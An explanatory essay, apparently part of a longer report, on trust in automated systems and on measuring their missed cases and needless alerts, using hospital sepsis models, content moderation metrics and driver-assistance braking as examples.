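People can also judge a system too harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do. Participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a human, and some first saw forecasts from one or both. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were more likely to reject it, even when it had beaten the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

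Later research has not found a general dislike of algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes early results as consistent and later ones as mixed, with some studies finding that people prefer algorithms. In Antoniou's preregistered experiment, participants judged answers to economics questions and learned that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not favour the economists. However, they had not seen either source make repeated mistakes, so the result is limited evidence of how people react to seeing an algorithm fail.

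Studies also define aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every rejection of correct AI advice as aversion, and finds it in 45.1% of answers from the general public and 44.4% from the US Military Academy at West Point. This definition would include someone who was simply sure of a different answer.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how feedback affects trust. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students, choosing between two options, got only 47% right. The researchers instructed some chatbots to argue for the correct answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

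When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot, which was always right, 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they could not tell the two apart. They followed the helpful chatbot 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

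*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave participants no feedback, in a task where an AI judged whether people in images were over 21. Participants as a group showed no learning.

Trust in Jones and colleagues' chatbots started high and fell when participants saw errors, rather than growing gradually as the helpful ones proved themselves. People also relied on chatbots more than on human advisers (83% against 65%), which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines. But having a good record affected trust in chatbots more than trust in people. Since trust started high, this may be partly because mistakes reduced trust in chatbots more, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict.

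The experiments on "aversion" and "overreliance" are more consistent than those labels suggest. People tend to trust a system a fair amount until they see it fail, and then they may trust it too little. Whether they trust it too much or too little should therefore depend on which failures they can see. But the experiments tested advice and forecasts, and Jones and colleagues revealed either every correct answer or none. People using a real warning system learn only some of the outcomes, and which ones they learn depends on what the system did.

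### Which mistake to expect

Overconfidence in a system is likely to be most common when the event is rare, unnecessary interventions end well, and missed cases are discovered elsewhere. Many hospital alerts meet all these conditions, particularly when the treatment has few obvious side effects. But staff can also take a good outcome after an alert as a sign that it was a false alarm. They will probably count the case as a rescue if the patient looked ill when the alert came, and as a nuisance if the patient was sitting up reading. Enough nuisance alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings properly.

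People are more likely to distrust a system too much when its errors are immediate and plainly its fault, as when a car brakes for no reason on a motorway. Readers and authors on a platform mostly see moderation's errors, so they will probably underrate it even if it works well. The company's staff, looking at a log of removals, could easily overrate it.

A person supervising a self-driving car may trust it too much at first and too little later. Thousands of uneventful miles can feel like proof that the car is safe. If it then swerves at a shadow, the driver may switch the system off for good. Whether this is an overreaction depends on how often the driver would have made a dangerous mistake over the same miles, which is hard to know because drivers don't keep a log of their own near-misses.

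## Finding the cases a system missed

To learn how many patients its warning system misses, a hospital has to check patients who never set off a warning. Nearly all of them are fine, so the work is tedious, and staff tend to check the flagged patients carefully and the others hardly at all. Checking mainly the cases a system flagged causes *verification bias*, which usually makes the system seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

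### How verification bias works

In the invented hospital, 100 of the 600 flagged patients deteriorated, and so did 80 of the 9,400 unflagged ones. Suppose staff can tell whether a patient deteriorated only by reading the patient's chart. They read all 600 flagged charts and a random sample of 470 unflagged charts, or one in twenty.

1. In the flagged charts they find all 100 deteriorations.
2. In the 470 unflagged charts they find about 4 of the 80.
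3. They have now confirmed 104 deteriorations, and the system flagged 100 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of deteriorations that it flagged, seems to be 96%.
4. The correct figure is 100 out of 180, or 56%. The other 76 deteriorations are in charts nobody read.

The same shortcut makes the system look worse at not flagging patients who stayed well. Of the 966 patients whom staff confirmed had stayed well, the system left 466 (48%) unflagged, compared with 95% of all patients who stayed well.

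Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It scales up what the staff found in each group to the size of the whole group:

Sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of checked charts in each group that show a deterioration. Here N₊p₊ = 600 × 100/600 = 100 and N₋p₋ = 9,400 × 4/470 = 80, which gives the correct 56%.

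The correction assumes that, among patients with the same flag status, whether a chart is checked is unrelated to whether the patient deteriorated. Random selection guarantees this. Suppose instead staff read 470 unflagged charts because a relative had complained or a nurse was worried, and these include 20 of the 80 deteriorations. The formula then gives 400 missed cases instead of 80, and a sensitivity of 20%. If staff record why they chose each chart, they can apply the formula separately to patients with and without complaints, but they still have to read some charts from both groups.

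Doctors often decide whom to test using information that isn't in the data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that look for signs of blocked heart arteries in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only patients whose doctors send them for an invasive test get a definite answer. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

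Three models trained on tested patients scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting who would have a serious cardiac event within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. The scores are not strictly comparable because the two outcomes differ, but Schubert and colleagues explain the drop convincingly. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, so a model can learn to treat a normal ECG as a danger sign, and an evaluator who looked only at tested patients would approve it.

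### Auditing patients nobody flagged

The safest approach is to choose unflagged charts at random. If the invented hospital draws 1,000 of its 9,400 unflagged patients, reviewers should find 8 or 9 deteriorations, a share p of about 0.85%. The usual 95% range is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1,000), or 0.28% to 1.42%. Across all 9,400 unflagged patients, that is about 26 to 134 missed cases, so even after reviewing 1,000 charts, the hospital could only place the system's sensitivity between 43% and 79%.

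Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of the charts from patients who scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose the 940 highest-scoring unflagged patients include 60 of the 80 missed cases, and the other 8,460 include 20. Reviewers should find about 25 cases if they read 400 charts from the high-scoring group, and 1 or 2 if they read 600 from the rest. They then have to weight each case by the number of patients it represents, which is 2.35 in the high-scoring group (940 ÷ 400) and 14.1 in the rest (8,460 ÷ 600). The estimate is still 80 on average, but the range narrows to roughly 40 to 120.

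It is easy to sample too heavily near the threshold. With 900 charts from near the threshold and 100 from everyone else, the range widens to about 0 to 160, because one case among the 100 would stand for 85 patients. Reviewers who read only near-threshold charts would never find a patient the system scored as perfectly safe, or one it could not score because a blood test was missing.

An audit can find no missed cases in its sample even when the system missed some. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* describes an alert that went off 795 times in three months and identified nearly 300 confirmed cases of sepsis. The researchers also checked a random sample of patients without alerts and found no sepsis. They concluded only that missed cases may be uncommon, and could not formally calculate the sensitivity. By a common rule of thumb, finding no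 cases in n charts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n. In the invented hospital, finding no deteriorations in 300 charts would be compatible with up to 94 missed cases, which is more than the system actually missed.

### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers don't need to sample if they can work out every patient's outcome from the records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, did this for the first version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. It covers 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and applies the same definition of sepsis to all of them, whether or not the model flagged them. Some wards had already begun showing staff the alerts. The researchers excluded stays in which staff could have received one, because treatment prompted by an alert might have changed the outcome.

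Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model failed to flag 1,709 of them (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so about 12% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement is about when sepsis begins. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, but they most need help with the cases they overlook.

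For the same reason, a flag that comes after clinicians already suspect sepsis should not count as a detection. It comes too late to speed up treatment, which is the problem the nurse at UC Davis described with the chest sensor. The flag may also depend on the clinician's judgment. Epic's first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed them could raise the patient's score.

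Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at Michigan to measure how much a model's detection rate depends on which scores are counted. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases when they counted every score up to discharge, but 38% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then dropped all scores from after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. With those scores removed, the model flagged only 20% of cases, and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

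The 20% may somewhat understate the model's performance, because doctors order these tests for other reasons too, and an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. But the 2021 study also suggests that the model added little. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases that had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the 2,552 total. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

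Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, but Epic pointed out that most of the studies in that review tested its first-generation models. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When they counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

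To compare false alarms, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases, so the 60% is not a finding. They also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the 60% to 42%, though no system could have given much warning in these cases.

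Clinicians at all four sites were seeing the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis included these orders, so some predictions could have been self-fulfilling. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

Two other evaluations avoided the problem by running the second version in *silent mode*, where the software records its scores but shows them to nobody. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.89, but dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues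 (2026) tested Epic's general version at three hospitals near Boston. It flagged 62% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of two hours.

| Evaluation | Version | Scores counted | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | 1 | Before onset | 33% | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
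| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before onset | 38% | 8% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before onset and any sign of treatment | 20% | 5% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before onset | 60% (chosen in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before onset | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | In the 8 hours before onset | 62% | 14.5% |

The evaluations used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so the table is not a ranking. It also gives the model credit for a patient if any one of many scores was high enough. Tuttle and colleagues also scored each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. This lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct.

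### Harmful posts that stay up

Platforms have too many posts to review them all, so some check random samples of what people view. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses such samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of all content views that were of content that breaks its rules. Sampling views rather than posts gives more weight to posts with large audiences.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views.

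YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, leaving out spam. The rate was 0.16% to 0.18% when YouTube (2021) first published it. The NZ Herald reported that it had been 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017, and that YouTube would not disclose the total number of violative views.

Neither measure is a miss rate. Prevalence depends on how much harmful content people post and how far it spreads, as well as on how much of it the platform misses. Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. If that is right, its systems may have missed the same share of violent content as before, while the total amount grew.

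Companies also publish the share of removals that they found "proactively", but this doesn't measure how much they missed. The hateful-conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the *proactive rate* as the share of content Meta acted on that the company found before users reported it. The rate excludes posts that Meta never acted on. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts on each of two platforms. One platform removes 900 and the other 100, and each finds 95% of its removals before a user reports them. Both have a proactive rate of 95%, though one missed 100 posts and the other missed 900. A platform could also raise its rate by making the report button harder to find, because users would then report fewer posts before the platform found them.

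These figures are easy to misread. In 2021 YouTube said that its automated systems detected 94% of violating content, which can only mean content that YouTube eventually found. But the NZ Herald wrote that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Readers can't tell from this how many scam ads stayed up.

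Prevalence can also hide a serious problem that affects few people. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress. Violent threats rose sharply in the six months after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025, compared with the six months before. These comments are such a small part of Facebook that they could get much worse without noticeably changing overall prevalence. Relaxing a rule also lowers prevalence, because posts that no longer break the rule stop counting. The reverse happened at YouTube in early 2025, when stricter rules on gambling slightly raised the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

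### Failures that drivers correct

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch whatever the system misses. Suppose a system fails to respond to 20 of 1,000 hazards, and drivers brake or swerve in time for 19 of those 20. A count of crashes would include only one of the 20 failures. If crashes then fell, the system might have improved, or drivers might have become more attentive.

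The car may record the 19 takeovers, but a takeover does not prove that the system failed. The driver may have braked for a hazard that the car was about to handle. Reviewers can examine a random sample of takeovers to estimate how many were necessary. They also need a sample of drives without takeovers, because a driver looking at a phone may not notice the car running a red light at an empty junction.

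Two fatal crashes in 2024 show what can happen when a driver-assistance system misses a hazard and the driver doesn't step in. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes both. Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In San antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both other cars. In both crashes, investigators found no sign that the driver or the system braked or steered before impact.

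Ford had accepted some misses to avoid needless braking. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, because the detected object might be a sign or a bridge. The separate emergency braking system brakes only when its confidence in a detection is very high. In Philadelphia, it detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to trigger braking.

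The driver-monitoring system also missed a case in San Antonio. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total and mostly looked at the navigation screen. The system rated him as attentive and gave no alert. It warns drivers who look away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

Moments before the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet came upon the same Honda and changed lanes just in time. If the Ford's driver had also changed lanes in time, BlueCruise would have failed in the same way, but there would have been no crash to investigate.

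Ford nearly missed even these crashes. It learned of the first one two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the second about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA, while Tesla, which relies heavily on transmitted data, reported 2,439, about 85% of all those reported. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain such a gap. It looks more like verification bias, in which a manufacturer that looks harder for crashes appears to have more of them.

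### What an audit can still miss

When missed cases are rare, even a few reviewer errors can badly distort an audit's estimate. Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000 unflagged charts recognise 80% of real deteriorations and wrongly report a deterioration in 1% of the other charts. They will report about 7 real cases and 10 false ones, and the hospital will estimate 157 missed cases instead of 80. A second reviewer, who preferably doesn't know which patients the system flagged, can catch many of these errors.

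Careful reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a case. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, depending on the definition. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training of the reviewers who label the samples.

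Random sampling is unlikely to find the rarest failures. If a car fails dangerously once in a million drives, someone who reviews 1,000 random drives has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Reviewing every case where a person took over or the car braked hard finds more failures, but it misses those that led to neither.

The hardest cases to find are those that nobody recognises even on review. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If the staff don't suspect sepsis and the software doesn't flag it, the missing alert is counted as correct. A larger sample would not fix this error. A scam that fools reviewers similarly lowers a platform's measured prevalence of violations. Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and if that AI fails to detect the same violations as the systems that remove posts, the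 measurement will leave them out. Auditors can test for this by adding known violations to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch, but only for kinds of violation that somebody has already learned to recognise.

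## Telling needless interventions from successful ones

Two patients in the invented hospital each set off an alert at noon. Staff treat both, and both are well the next morning. One would have deteriorated without the treatment and the other would have been fine, but both records show an alert, a treatment and no deterioration. Staff can find missed cases by reading enough charts, but they can't tell from the charts which treatments were needed, because no chart records what would have happened without treatment.

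That is why the system's predictions look worse in the invented hospital's log than they are. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, appears to be 17% (100 in 600) instead of 20% (120 in 600), and its sensitivity 56% (100 in 180) instead of 60% (120 in 200).

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derived formulas that undo this error:

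True precision = recorded precision − E/F

True sensitivity = 1 − M/(R − E)

E is the change in the event rate that the system causes, F is the share of patients it flags, M is the share of all patients who deteriorate without a flag, and R is the recorded event rate. In the invented hospital, the system lowers the event rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, so E is −0.2 percentage points and R is 1.8%. F is 6% and M is 0.8%. The precision is 16.7% + 3.3% = 20%, and the sensitivity is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 60%.

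To use the formulas, the hospital must already know E, the net number of deteriorations the system prevented (here 20), which is what it most wants to find out. If it wrongly believed E was 60, it would calculate a precision of 27%. Ansari and colleagues suggest estimating E from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it since the system arrived. The hospital would then need to know the treatment's effect, which researchers may be able to study separately. The formulas also assume that the system affects patients only through its alerts. Even with a perfect value for E, they cannot separate the 30 saves from the 10 caused harms, because E is only the difference between them.

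### Good models that seem to get worse

The errors in the invented hospital are small because its treatment rarely works. Ansari and colleagues simulated larger ones, using a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86. They took patients whom the model had flagged but staff had not treated, assumed that staff now treated some of them, and assumed that treatment prevented the event in some of those. As the shares treated and prevented both approached 100%, the AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model's scores had not changed. A value that far below 0.5 means that high-scoring patients have fewer events than low-scoring ones, as would happen if staff treated nearly every flagged patient and nearly always prevented the event. Real treatments work far less well, so 0.24 is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

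*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patients' blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. The model looks less accurate the more closely staff follow it and the better the treatment works. A hospital that sees this drop in accuracy may switch the model off or adjust it.

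### Harmful models that look accurate

The reverse can happen too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

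Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC signals harm. They assumed that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treated no one before and now treats those at high risk, a fall in AUROC means the model helped and a rise means it did harm. If the hospital treated everyone before and now treats only those with a good outlook, as in the cancer example, a rise again means harm. Most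 hospitals previously treated some but not all patients, so they can't rely on this rule, and the researchers don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

They also studied calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the event. In the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed anyone's outcome. Either staff treated the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment made no difference to the patients affected. A hospital that requires its models to stay calibrated on recorded outcomes could therefore end up keeping the ones that don't change outcomes.

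This does not explain every poor score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that benefits to patients might help explain results like the Epic sepsis model's low AUROC at Michigan. That explanation fits the Michigan result poorly, because the researchers there had excluded the hospital stays in which staff could have received an alert.

### Retraining a model on its own results

Developers often retrain models on recent data, but those data include the effects of the models' earlier predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives certain stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients don't get it and die, so the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to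 save some of them, but the hospital has no way of noticing.

The hospital's data have *selective labels*, meaning that they record the outcome under only one of the possible decisions. The hospital learns only how these patients fare without ECMO. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment only for the loans they grant.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how wrong a model can become when it is retrained without the outcomes of rejected cases. In their simplest example, every loan applicant would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The lender's model can only adjust how strongly it favours the rarer type. If the lender could see every outcome, retraining would reduce that preference to zero and the lender would accept everyone. But a lender that starts with a slight preference accepts only the rarer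 type, sees all of them repay, and strengthens the preference to its maximum. It keeps rejecting the other 90%, all of whom would have repaid, and finds no errors in its records. The example is contrived, because the model cannot represent the fact that both types repay. But it shows that missing outcomes can cause this failure without any change in the applicants' behaviour.

Their remedy is to give each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities, based on similar applicants whom the lender accepted, and to train the model for the worst case within that range. In simulated lending with 100,000 applicants per round, the ranges shrank to about 8 percentage points, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained on every outcome. The method requires the lender to know how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, which it cannot learn from accepted applicants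 alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

The problem is harder to notice in hospitals. The lender's missing outcomes are blank, but the hospital's records show an outcome for every treated patient, and it is easy to mistake that outcome for what would have happened without treatment.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed what happens over many rounds of retraining. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating if untreated. Suppose also that staff treat more of them when the predicted risk is higher, so that the recorded risk is 40% minus half the predicted risk.

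| Round | Predicted risk | Recorded risk, used for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The predictions settle at only two-thirds of the untreated risk. Hardt proves that this kind of retraining converges whenever the model's influence is weak enough. If the influence is strong, developers can still make retraining converge by penalising large predictions during training. When the model influences every group equally, the final predictions are proportional to the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, so they still rank patients correctly.

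Treatment does not help every group equally, though. If a second group has a 30% risk that no treatment can reduce, Hardt's formula for uneven effects keeps its prediction at 30%, while the first group's settles at 26.7%. The retrained model then ranks patients nobody can help above patients staff could save.

Hardt also shows how to recover the untreated risk from three successive models. In the table, the prediction falls by 20 points and then rises by 10, so each change is −0.5 times the one before. The untreated risk is then 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds, and few hospitals could meet that condition for long.

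How much damage retraining does in practice depends on how often alerts change outcomes. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) investigated this for CHARTWatch, the Toronto warning system, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers then simulated retraining. CHARTWatch most resembled the simulations in which an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. In those simulations, each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2 percentage points, but the losses added up over time.

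Excluding flagged patients from the training data if they had no event seemed to help. But in the invented hospital, this would remove the 470 needless interventions along with the 30 saves, and leave only the 100 flagged patients who deteriorated. A model trained on the remaining data could greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients. The AUROC might not reveal this, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

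### Cars that brake for nothing

Needless braking should be easier to recognise, since a driver can usually see that the road is empty. In June 2026 NHTSA (2026) closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731, for a total of about 25,900 without duplicates, or one for every 27 cars.

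The complaints mostly described a car on cruise control or Autopilot that slowed by 10 to 20 mph within a few seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane and typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

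The number of complaints is a poor guide to how often the cars braked needlessly. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by mid-February 2022, when it opened the investigation. It noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the investigation's opening and media coverage. Only 45 incidents were reported in 2024 and 19 in 2025. In early 2022 Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem, so the cars may have improved. Owners may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the feature, or seen no point in complaining again.

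Reported harm is much worse in an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking system may brake for objects that aren't there. NHTSA (2025) moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in October 2025. It reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the defect, or one for every 720 trucks. Of the reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The Teslas drew complaints at about 27 times that rate, with no known crashes. People may be more likely to report needless braking if it ends in a crash, so the share of these incidents that cause crashes may be lower than the 7% found in the truck reports. But the contrast still shows that counting complaints is a bad way to rank systems by danger.

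The severity of the braking doesn't obviously explain the difference. Daimler told NHTSA that most false activations slow the truck by only 5 mph, less than the Tesla drivers described. Some of the same truck models carry a different braking system, OnGuard, which has had significantly fewer claims. The higher rate of needless braking may therefore be avoidable, but complaints about needless braking can't show whether OnGuard achieves its lower rate by missing more real hazards.

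### When clinicians override an alert

Hospitals also record how clinicians respond to alerts. An *override*, in which a clinician does not do what the alert recommends, does not necessarily mean the alert was needless. Much of the evidence is about prescribing alerts that follow fixed rules, but clinicians face a similar choice when a trained model produces the alert.

Override rates vary widely. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons, with rates of 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness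 of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the rate ranged from 46% to 96%.

An alert's design can also affect the rate. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system stopped the prescription after 1% of reminders, 54% of warnings and 97% of mandatory alerts. The mandatory alerts concerned more serious problems, so their design does not explain the whole difference.

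Clinicians often override an alert without rejecting it. In the blood-pressure study, 650 of the 742 overrides (88%) came with a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so the alert may have done what its designers wanted. An alert can also be right about the patient but reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

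Other overrides are mistakes. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts (32%) inappropriate, because the combinations exposed patients to dangers such as seizures or sharp falls in blood pressure. The most common reason clinicians gave was "will monitor as recommended", and a log of reasons doesn't show whether they then monitored the patient.

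The logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who changed an order after an alert later re-entered the same prescription. The researchers counted re-entry within 48 hours as an override, but a simple log would record that the physician had complied.

Overridden alerts show what happens to some flagged patients without treatment, but staff would mostly override alerts about patients who looked well. These are selective labels again, because the nurse's judgment determines which patients go untreated. Suppose staff in the invented hospital override 300 of the 600 alerts, and 20 of those patients (7%) deteriorate. The hospital still can't conclude that only 7% of its alerts are correct.

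One way to test whether an alert needs to interrupt people is to stop the interruptions and measure what changes. University of Iowa researchers did this in *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025). The alert appeared when a patient had at least two medications on hold for more than 48 hours. When it stopped interrupting clinicians, their clicks on it fell from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The median time on hold did not change significantly, going from 81.5 to 85.6 hours. The study compared two periods, so it could have missed a small effect, but it is much better evidence that the interruptions were needless than a high override rate would have been.

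Needless alerts can also make staff ignore the useful ones. Tuttle and colleagues measured 4% precision for individual predictions by Epic's sepsis model, which would mean 24 wrong alerts for every correct one. Of the 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them.

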